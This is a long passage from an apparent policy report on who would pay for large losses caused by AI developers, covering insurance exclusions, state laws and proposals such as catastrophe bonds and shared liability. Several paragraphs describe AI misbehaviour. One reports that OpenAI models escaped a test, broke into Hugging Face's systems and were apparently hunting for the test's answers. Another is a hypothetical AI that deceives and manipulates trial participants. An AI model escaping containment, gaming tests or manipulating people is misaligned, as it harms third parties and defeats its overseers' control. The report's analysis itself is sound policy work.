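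Consumer prices may also be the wrong index for injuries, since medical prices have risen faster. If a minimum grew by 2.8% a year and the harm by 4.2%, the coverage ratio would still halve in about 51 years, compared with 17 without indexation.

Offshore drilling shows how far a liability limit can fall behind actual harm. In 1990, Congress limited an offshore operator's liability for damage from a spill to $75 million, on top of the full cost of removing the oil. The limit was still $75 million in 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to only about $124 million. BP, which was responsible for the well, agreed to waive the limit and eventually paid tens of billions of dollars. Since 1990, drilling had moved into much deeper water, where a blown-out well was far harder to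 stop, and an inflation adjustment would not have accounted for that change.

Some of the rules partly deal with growth by setting an amount per unit. A tanker's limit rises in proportion to its tonnage, and the American insurance rule for airlines requires more cover for planes with more seats. Setting an amount per unit works when harm grows in proportion to something easy to count. The nuclear scheme also has an amount per unit, but the units are the reactors that contribute to the payout, so the money available falls as plants close.

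Launch licensing comes closest to following the harm. The FAA's estimate rises if an accident would be more destructive. It can also rise if accidents become more likely, because a larger loss may then pass the one in ten million threshold. But the requirement depends on the estimate, which can also contain old numbers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the FAA still valued each casualty at $3 million, the figure it had adopted in 1988.

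## What would pay for a large loss caused by an AI developer today?

Most of the money would have to come from the developer. OpenAI reportedly has no more than $300 million of insurance for AI risks, and the main AI laws in America and Europe regulate safety and disclosure but do not regulate developers' ability to pay for harm. The largest developers now hold enough cash to pay damages of $20 billion. As recently as mid-2025, it was doubtful that OpenAI or Anthropic did. Smaller developers could not pay that much, and a far larger loss could bankrupt almost any developer.

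### The $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout asked which frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most Trout thinks any one company can insure, not a forecast of the harm AI might do. The largest policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars each, and a company with several policies might have total coverage in the low tens of billions. A developer that could survive a $20 billion liability could therefore pay for any loss that insurers could plausibly cover, but perhaps not for a larger one.

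Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay for a large loss, but that many startups would probably go bankrupt. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in finding that developers need it. But Trout plays down the judgment-proof problem, the usual economic case for compulsory insurance, and argues that the race for market share is a bigger reason developers neglect catastrophic risks. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

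The finances of the two best-known startups have changed enormously since then.

| Developer | Position in mid-2025 | Later position | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Over $100 billion of profit in 2025 | Yes, from less than three months' profit |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2 billion a year, no profit | About $240 billion in cash after selling shares in November 2026 | Yes |
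| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, loss of about $5 billion | About $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, then $122 billion raised | Very probably |
| Cohere | Revenue of about $100 million a year | Twenty years of revenue, even if revenue has grown tenfold | Almost certainly not |

Anthropic's figure adds the proceeds of its share sales to the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before going public, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The public sale and a private one alongside it raised $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that money went to the company, because existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the shares, worth $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

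OpenAI's position is less certain. 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*, summarised a Financial Times report on the company's audited accounts, which showed total assets of just over $50 billion at the end of 2025, nearly half of it cash. A $20 billion judgment at that point would have taken most of the cash. That should no longer be true after OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, although investors sometimes pay for such large rounds in instalments. OpenAI also spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

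### How long will the cash last?

Neither company has to keep this money for victims, and both raised it to spend. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in Anthropic's prospectus. The company can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, which is almost twice its cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. The payments fall due over several years and revenue is growing fast, so this doesn't mean the company is insolvent. But a developer that could easily pay $20 billion in 2026 might not be able to in 2029.

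If a developer went bankrupt, the victims would usually have to share what was left with its suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Suppose it had $60 billion in cash and owed $150 billion to computing suppliers and $50 billion to victims. Each creditor would get 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $15 billion. The victims would get more if the suppliers could rent the computers to somebody else, because that would reduce the suppliers' claims.

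Victims could collect little else. OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026, but it was investing only $46 million a quarter in equipment and other long-lived assets (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Anthropic invested $482 million in the first half of the year, which was little compared with its revenue of $16.3 billion. Both have mostly rented their computers. Apart from cash, they own mainly software and know-how, and much of the know-how would leave with the staff, because California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

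### Why a high valuation does not help victims

Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is 75 times the sum in Trout's test, but the company does not have $1.5 trillion. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares in the offering. The rest belong to founders, employees and investors, who don't have to pay the company's debts.

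A company can turn its valuation into money for victims only by selling new shares or borrowing, and it would have to do so after the disaster. New investors will put in money only if the company's value at that point, including its cash but before subtracting the damages, is greater than the damages. Otherwise, everything they put in goes to the victims, and their shares are worth nothing.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $200 billion of harm. If customers stay and the company is still worth $500 billion, it can raise the money and pay in full. If it has to withdraw its main model and is worth only $150 billion, it can't raise anything, and the victims will get at most $150 billion. A worse accident is likely to make *L* larger and *W* smaller.

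Governments could also cut off a developer's income when it needed the money to pay for a loss. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models. The restriction ended within three weeks, but a government would probably keep one in place for longer after a real disaster.

Valuations can also fall without a disaster. In October 2026, investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later, it was priced at least $300 billion lower.

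### Ordinary insurance and its exclusions

Three common types of business policy might pay for some of the harm an AI developer causes. Trout describes what each could cover:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built AI agent gave a customer wrong information or put a bug in the customer's code.
- Commercial general liability insurance might pay if an AI system built into a physical product injured somebody or damaged property.
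- Cyber insurance might occasionally pay if an agent created a security hole or made a data breach worse.

Few of these policies mention AI, but their general wording may cover AI losses that nobody considered when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover. American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and brokers said in 2025 that they expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen by then, such as those from false statements by chatbots.

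Existing policies are less likely to cover a catastrophe. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid and businesses lose $10 billion in sales. The infrastructure exclusion would probably apply, and if a foreign government had directed the agent, the war exclusion might too. General liability insurance would not cover the lost sales either, since it mainly covers injuries and physical damage.

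Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, however many people sue. If one error leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays $5 million in all, or an average of $100,000 per lawsuit.

### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability took effect in January 2026. The fullest account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It cites press reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests.

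Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a hospital misreads a scan and the patient's lawyer alleges that AI software contributed, an insurer with this exclusion could refuse to pay even if the doctor never used it. Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy limit. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting a further exclusion for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

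An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer puts it in a policy. AIG, one of the companies that filed an exclusion, said it had no current plans to use it. CSIS predicts that exclusions will become normal when businesses next renew their policies.

CSIS also reproduces a table that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight types of insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 are covered. This count overstates the gap because it includes combinations that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under employment insurance. Product and general liability policies still offered cover for injuries and physical damage caused by defective AI, which are the kinds of loss that motor insurance minimums are meant to cover.

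### Cover sold specifically for AI

A few insurers sell AI-specific policies with low limits. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors, false statements and breaches of regulations. AIUC, Trout's employer, insures companies including ElevenLabs, which makes voice software.

| Cover | Reported limit | Share of a $20 billion loss |
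|---|---|---|
| Armilla, per customer | $25 million | 0.1% |
| AIUC, per customer | $50 million | 0.25% |
| OpenAI's own cover for AI risks | $300 million | 1.5% |

The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from people who described its policy to the Financial Times in October 2025, so the company may have bought more cover since. But that amount was already too small for the lawsuits developers face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and paid it from its own funds. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

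Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty model could harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $200 million. If every business uses the same model and all the losses happen together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The insurer would then need about fifty times as much in reserve to sell the same policies.

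Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is better evidence of what insurers can cover, because Anthropic has tried to buy insurance.

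OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A developer that put $1 billion into a captive would set that money aside for claims, which could keep it from being spent on computers. But the money would still be the developer's own, and victims would gain outside money only if the captive bought its own insurance from other companies.

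Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $200,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a faulty agent could recover at most $200,000, unless an exception applied, such as the one for copyright claims. The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, but they may find it easier to sue the business that used the AI than the company that built it. That business may have little money and, increasingly, no insurance that covers AI.

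America has no fund for AI accidents like the one for oil spills, and AI developers don't have to share one another's losses as nuclear plant owners do. Victims, their own insurers and taxpayers would bear whatever the developer could not pay, unless Congress approved more help afterwards.

### What the law required in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish how they manage serious risks. It does not require them to buy insurance or prove that they could pay damages. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier, vetoed bill that focused more on liability. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. These penalties go to the state, so victims would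 have to sue separately for compensation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An audit might reveal that a developer is careless, but none of these duties ensures that the developer can compensate the people it harms.

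By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That would make it clearer who owes the money, but a developer could still be unable to pay. None of the three proposals has a financial responsibility requirement among its main provisions.

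In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI. A revised EU law on defective products now treats software and AI as products, which should help some injured people, but it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. The EU's AI Act requires liability insurance from the outside bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, but not from the developers of the most capable models. Its fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, go to public budgets.

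### Insurance pays only when somebody is liable

A duty to insure would not be enough by itself, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In the earlier example, which assumed strict liability, a fully insured injurer takes a $5,000 precaution because it saves $10,000 in premiums. If victims had only a 30% chance of winning in court, a fair premium would be 30% as large and the precaution would save $3,000, so the injurer would drop it. Victims would recover an average of 30% of their losses. Raising the minimum would not change either result, because the injurer already has cover for the whole harm.

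Victims of an AI accident could lose in court for several reasons. Negligence would be hard to prove because courts have barely begun to decide what counts as proper care in building an AI model. American courts also often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. And it may be impossible to show that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a criminal who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the program that exploits it, in which case the victim may never learn that the criminal used AI.

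Victims may not get paid even when everyone agrees on what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety restrictions for the test, and the models were apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that would settle what it was owed. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences against such attacks, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. The harm was small, and a court might well have found OpenAI liable. A victim with less money than Hugging Face would find it harder to bring such a case.

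Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that clearer liability would make most AI systems safer, even with insurance. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers mostly judge customers by questionnaires that miss important technical details. Premiums depend largely on a customer's revenue and industry, and a customer that improves its security often pays no less. This illustrates Shavell's condition that insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe it. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore think California was right to start with reporting, which would give insurers and regulators the data they lack.

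Their argument is about prevention, however, and is much weaker as an objection to compensating victims. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one can still pay the people either of them injures, as long as it has charged enough to stay solvent.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the main AI product for which American law already requires proof of ability to pay. Under a 2012 California law, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, before it tests its cars on public roads. That is far more than an ordinary driver needs. But the amount is the same whether a manufacturer runs five cars or a thousand, and it does not rise with inflation.

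California does not seem to have raised the amount since. After 14 years of price growth at 2.8% a year, $5 million buys what about $3.4 million bought in 2012. The number of driverless cars on the state's roads has grown much faster than prices, so the cover per car has fallen far more than it would have from inflation alone.

One serious injury can already cost more than $5 million. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had struck her, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. General Motors could afford that, but a startup with only the required $5 million might not have been able to.

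Driverless trucks that carry general freight between states come under the same $750,000 federal minimum as other trucks.

British law addresses who is liable as well as the amount. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. Few such cars are on British roads yet, so the law has rarely been used.

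## What financial security have people proposed for AI developers?

Researchers and campaigners have published several plans for compensating victims of harm that frontier AI developers might cause, but none is law. The plans differ mainly in who would pay.

| Plan | Who would pay victims | Up to what amount |
|---|---|---|
| Broad duty to insure | Ordinary insurers, or the developer's own captive | About $100 million |
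| Narrow duty to insure | An insurer owned by the developers, or a compulsory pool of insurers | $2 billion or more |
| Strict liability alone | The developer | Whatever it has |
| Shared liability | The other developers | No stated limit |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $350 million to $500 million at first |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | The developer | Whatever it has |
| State indemnity | The government | No stated limit |

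### Two ways to require insurance

Trout compares a badly designed insurance mandate with a better one. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that could gain business from a mandate but did not fund the research.

The bad mandate is broad and shallow. Many companies would have to buy insurance, including those that only build products on other firms' models, but each would need only about $100 million of cover. Insurers could write in many exclusions, and a company could use its own captive insurer. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, underprice it to win customers, and wait to see what claims come in. They would exclude catastrophes, and large companies such as Google and Microsoft would use their captives. The mandate would therefore have little effect on the largest developers or on coverage for the largest losses.

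Cover of $100 million could pay for smaller accidents in full. Suppose a software company with $5 million in assets releases an AI agent that costs other businesses $60 million. With that cover, the victims could collect the full $60 million instead of $5 million, provided the company was liable and no exclusion applied.

The better mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes named in the law. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Cover from a captive, an insurer the developer itself owns, would not count.

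Hardly any insurers would sell such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount. Trout doesn't expect cover to be available much beyond $500 million. These figures come from private conversations, so they are only a rough guide.

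On its own, a requirement for $2 billion of cover could therefore halt frontier AI development, which Trout does not want. The first remedy is for developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Its members would get back any surplus and could lend it engineers who understand the models. If the developers wouldn't cooperate, the government could make insurers form a pool and sell the cover jointly. Premiums would be higher, and Trout sees the pool partly as a threat that would push developers towards a mutual. American nuclear plants use both kinds of insurer.

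A mutual with so few members would start out fragile. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover and paid 8% of the limit, or $160 million, a year, the mutual would collect $800 million in its first year. A single full claim that year would leave it $1.2 billion short, so it would need a loan, insurance of its own or more money from its members.

For the richest developers, $2 billion of cover would also add little to what victims could collect today, since these companies could already pay $20 billion. The cover would matter more if one of them later went bankrupt, because victims would not have to share the insurance money with the company's computing suppliers. While these companies remain solvent, the case for making them buy insurance depends mostly on whether an insurer would make them more careful.

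### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance has mostly paid for damage rather than improved computer security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. People hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then offer discounts to customers that used them. Instead, premiums rarely reflected how secure a customer was, and a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers also had a reason not to record incidents in detail, because people suing their customers might obtain the records. In 2022, after a decade of waiting for insurers to collect the data, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report attacks on critical infrastructure.

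Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard. Insurers have little data on past harm, the technology changes quickly, and experts don't agree on how to secure a model. Insurers have a nine-part test of whether they can cover a new kind of risk. CSIS reports a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three parts and struggled with five more. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require tests and audits now, in addition to incident reports.

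Trout replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections that customers must have. An AI insurer could likewise test a model by attacking it before agreeing to cover it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. It could also refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain safeguards, even if it couldn't work out exactly how much safer those safeguards make a model.

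Trout adds that even crudely priced insurance would discourage developers from doing too much too fast. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million for every $100 million of AI revenue, however safe the models are. A developer that expects a new agent to bring in $500 million would expect to pay an extra $5 million in premiums, and might drop the product if it was barely worth launching. But making the agent safer would not lower the developer's premium.

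The evidence that insurers can price disasters is mixed. In 2017 two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32% of their premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk well. The low ratio shows that insurers charged enough to stay solvent, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute, but it doesn't show that their customers became any safer.

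Nuclear power provides better evidence. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. According to Trout, this was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. Like AI insurers now, the nuclear insurers had very few past accidents to go on. But a reactor runs for decades, and AI developers release new models every few months, so an insurer would have much less time to learn how each model fails.

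Insurers can also withdraw cover after a disaster. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects and commercial flights stalled until the government stepped in. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, a similar withdrawal after one developer's accident could leave all the others unable to operate legally. Trout uses the September 11 example to argue for setting up a mutual insurer before an accident happens.

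Both sides agree that insurers need help from the law. When victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may save more by paying for good lawyers than by making its customers safer. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Strict liability for catastrophes would remove that incentive.

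### When is compulsory cover justified?

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory liability insurance for companies that operate high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, thought this was premature and set several conditions for such a duty:

- There should be evidence that the activity could cause more harm than the company could pay for.
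- Enough cover should be available to buy.
- The law should also accept other kinds of security, such as bonds, bank guarantees and a company's own reserves.
- The duty should fall on one party that controls the activity, and victims should be able to claim directly from whoever provides the security.

The first condition can exclude some high-risk systems. For example, a system that screens job applicants may count as high-risk because it can treat people unfairly, but it is unlikely to bankrupt its owner. The third condition is there because if a law accepted only insurance, insurers would become "de facto licensors of AI", able to stop a technology by declining to cover it.

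The narrow mandate only partly meets these conditions. Smaller frontier developers could easily cause more harm than they could pay for, but the largest would have to cause well over $20 billion of harm before the first condition applied to them. The mandate fails the second condition unless the mutual or the compulsory pool works. It also conflicts with the third, because Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with its own assets or captive insurer.

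This last disagreement is about what the cover is for. If the aim is to pay victims, a rich company's own money is enough. Faure and Li note that BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon spill and still paid enormous sums. Trout mainly wants an outsider to check the developer's judgment, but a captive belongs to the developer it would be checking. If captives were allowed, the largest developers would also have no reason to join a mutual, and smaller ones would have nowhere to buy cover.

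Both sides like the idea of a mutual, whose members insure one another. Faure and Li cite the associations through which shipowners cover one another's liability for oil spills, and suggest that members of such a group may spot carelessness better than an ordinary insurer would. Insurers are less keen on compulsory insurance. Their European federation, Insurance Europe, argues in *Updated key messages on AILD* that mandatory insurance "can only work for mature and homogenous markets", and that AI is not yet such a market. It may be right, but its members also want to stay free to choose their customers, which a compulsory pool would prevent.

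### Insurers instead of auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil (2026), a law professor, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check them, since an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

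Weil limits this requirement to harms that private insurers could pay for, and leaves the government to set the amount. Above that level, insurers have the same problem as developers. An insurer with $5 billion of capital loses $5 billion whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference.

A policy limit has the same effect. Under a $2 billion policy, the insurer loses at most $2 billion, so the premium can reflect the chance of a catastrophe but not how far the damage might exceed the limit. The narrow mandate shares this weakness. Weil answers that many precautions work against both large and small disasters. Better protection against model theft, for instance, reduces the risk of both an ordinary cyberattack and something much worse. But an insurer would have little reason to insist on an expensive precaution that helped only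 in the worst cases.

### Strict liability without proof of means

Insurance probably won't work without liability, as Weil and Arnold wrote in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that covers only the liability half. Under Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe, which means any of the following:

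- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

The bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or otherwise prove they can pay. Tsalidis (2026) presented the bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* and wrote that a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". That may explain why the bill doesn't rely on insurers, but most developers couldn't absorb such a loss either.

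Some of its provisions would still make payment more likely. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them. For example, if the company that modified the model was bankrupt, they could collect from a rich company that built the original. A parent company that manages its subsidiary's AI work would also be liable, though passive investors would not. Developers also could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers, as some do now. These provisions would not help if a single developer with little money caused the whole disaster.

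The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for making AI companies strictly liable ignores how much more it would cost to compensate people through insurance. This objection is stronger against strict liability for all AI injuries than against the model bill, which applies only to catastrophes, and few insurers would cover those anyway.

### Making developers pay for one another

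*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal applies an idea from American insurance, where other insurers in a state help pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers.

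Suppose one of five developers causes $150 billion of harm and can pay only $50 billion. The other four owe the remaining $100 billion. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion.

Friedman hopes this would give developers a reason to watch one another. A developer that found a way to keep models under control would also want its rivals to use it, because their accidents would cost it money. Sharing safety tools and agreeing on common standards might break competition law, so the statute could include an exemption.

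Developers might take more risks if their rivals had to help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, which leaves that developer with as much to lose as it has now. But this might destroy a company whose staff were best able to prevent the next accident, or let a less careful competitor buy what was left. The law could instead make the rivals start paying once the costs passed a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans that the responsible developer had to repay.

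Even so, basing the shares on computing power and revenue, as Friedman suggests, would do little to reward safety, because both mostly reflect a company's size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Safety test results would be a fairer basis, if regulators could find tests that developers couldn't easily game.

One developer's bankruptcy could also bankrupt others. If the developer that owes $20 billion has only $15 billion, it goes bankrupt too, and someone else has to cover the other $5 billion. A disaster would probably cut every AI company's income and share price just when they had to pay. The nuclear scheme limits this danger by capping what each reactor's owner must pay, but Friedman's article proposes no cap. A low cap would protect the other developers but leave victims with more of the loss.

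Friedman also accepts that shared liability would have little effect if victims rarely won in court.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond's term ended.

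The advantage for victims is that the money is already there and doesn't belong to the developer. It would still be available if the developer went bankrupt or the whole industry lost value. Under Friedman's plan, developers might be unable to pay their shares in those situations.

The amounts are small, however. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want an extra return of four to six times that. The developer's yearly payment would therefore be

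2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the amount covered.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year towards a shared bond, their combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 2.5% of a $20 billion loss. A developer paying $10 million a year for its own bond would get only about $70 million to $100 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market for these bonds could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made them compulsory and investors gained confidence.

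The richest developers could afford more cover. At the same prices, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million to $280 million a year, which is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. It is less clear whether enough investors would buy the bonds. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors would offset this risk by betting against technology shares.

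The contract also has to define the disaster that triggers payment. Basing payment on a court's award of damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years. Basing it on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner but might not match the harm. For example, a bond that pays when an AI-assisted attack cuts power to a million people for a day would pay nothing if a similar attack wiped the records of every hospital in a state. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two methods, so that a measurable event sets the money aside and a court then decides whether to release it.

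Reti and Weil would charge safer developers less, based on an independent safety index. No such index exists yet, though several organisations test models for dangerous abilities. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and might benefit from demand for these ratings.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that the danger might be greater than they had assumed. But investors might also stay away because the bonds were unfamiliar or the definition of a disaster was unclear, so weak demand would be hard to interpret.

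### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also make developers pay for disasters that nearly happen. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case reveals that the system will deceive people, and a more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the risk of that larger disaster.

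This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Let *H* be the harm from a disaster, *k* the number of near misses for each disaster, and *M* the most that a developer and its insurers could pay at once. To cover the whole risk, each near miss has to cost the developer *H*/*k*. The developer can pay that only if

*H* ≤ *k* × *M*.

Weil gives two examples, one with 1,000 near misses per disaster and one with 10. If a developer can pay $20 billion, the method can deal with disasters of up to $20 trillion in the first case but only $200 billion in the second. Only the first limit is high enough for a disaster on the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth for AI.

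A court would also have to estimate how much worse the harm could have been and how likely that was. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the harm was small, but Weil notes that the incident involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, which would also be part of the worst scenarios. Courts have almost no evidence for estimating the chance that such an escape would cause $1 trillion of harm, yet the punitive damages would be $100 million if a court put that chance at one in 10,000 and $10 billion if it chose one in 100.

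Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises this problem and three others. Punitive damages for harm that never happened might be unconstitutional. Accidents that reveal a larger danger might be hard to identify. And developers who are unsure what a jury would punish might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

Punitive damages also don't set money aside for a disaster's victims. The payment would normally go to the people hurt in the near miss, leaving the developer with less money if a disaster happened later. Weil's plan is meant to prevent disasters, and would need to be combined with one of the other plans to compensate victims.

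Weil and Trout also disagree about whether the law should cap what a developer can owe. Trout, who favours a high cap, suggests that raising it much beyond $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Weil argues that a cap, like the one for nuclear plants, makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people, because a developer would have no reason to care about harm above the cap. The dispute matters little for a developer that couldn't pay $200 billion.

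### A government guarantee

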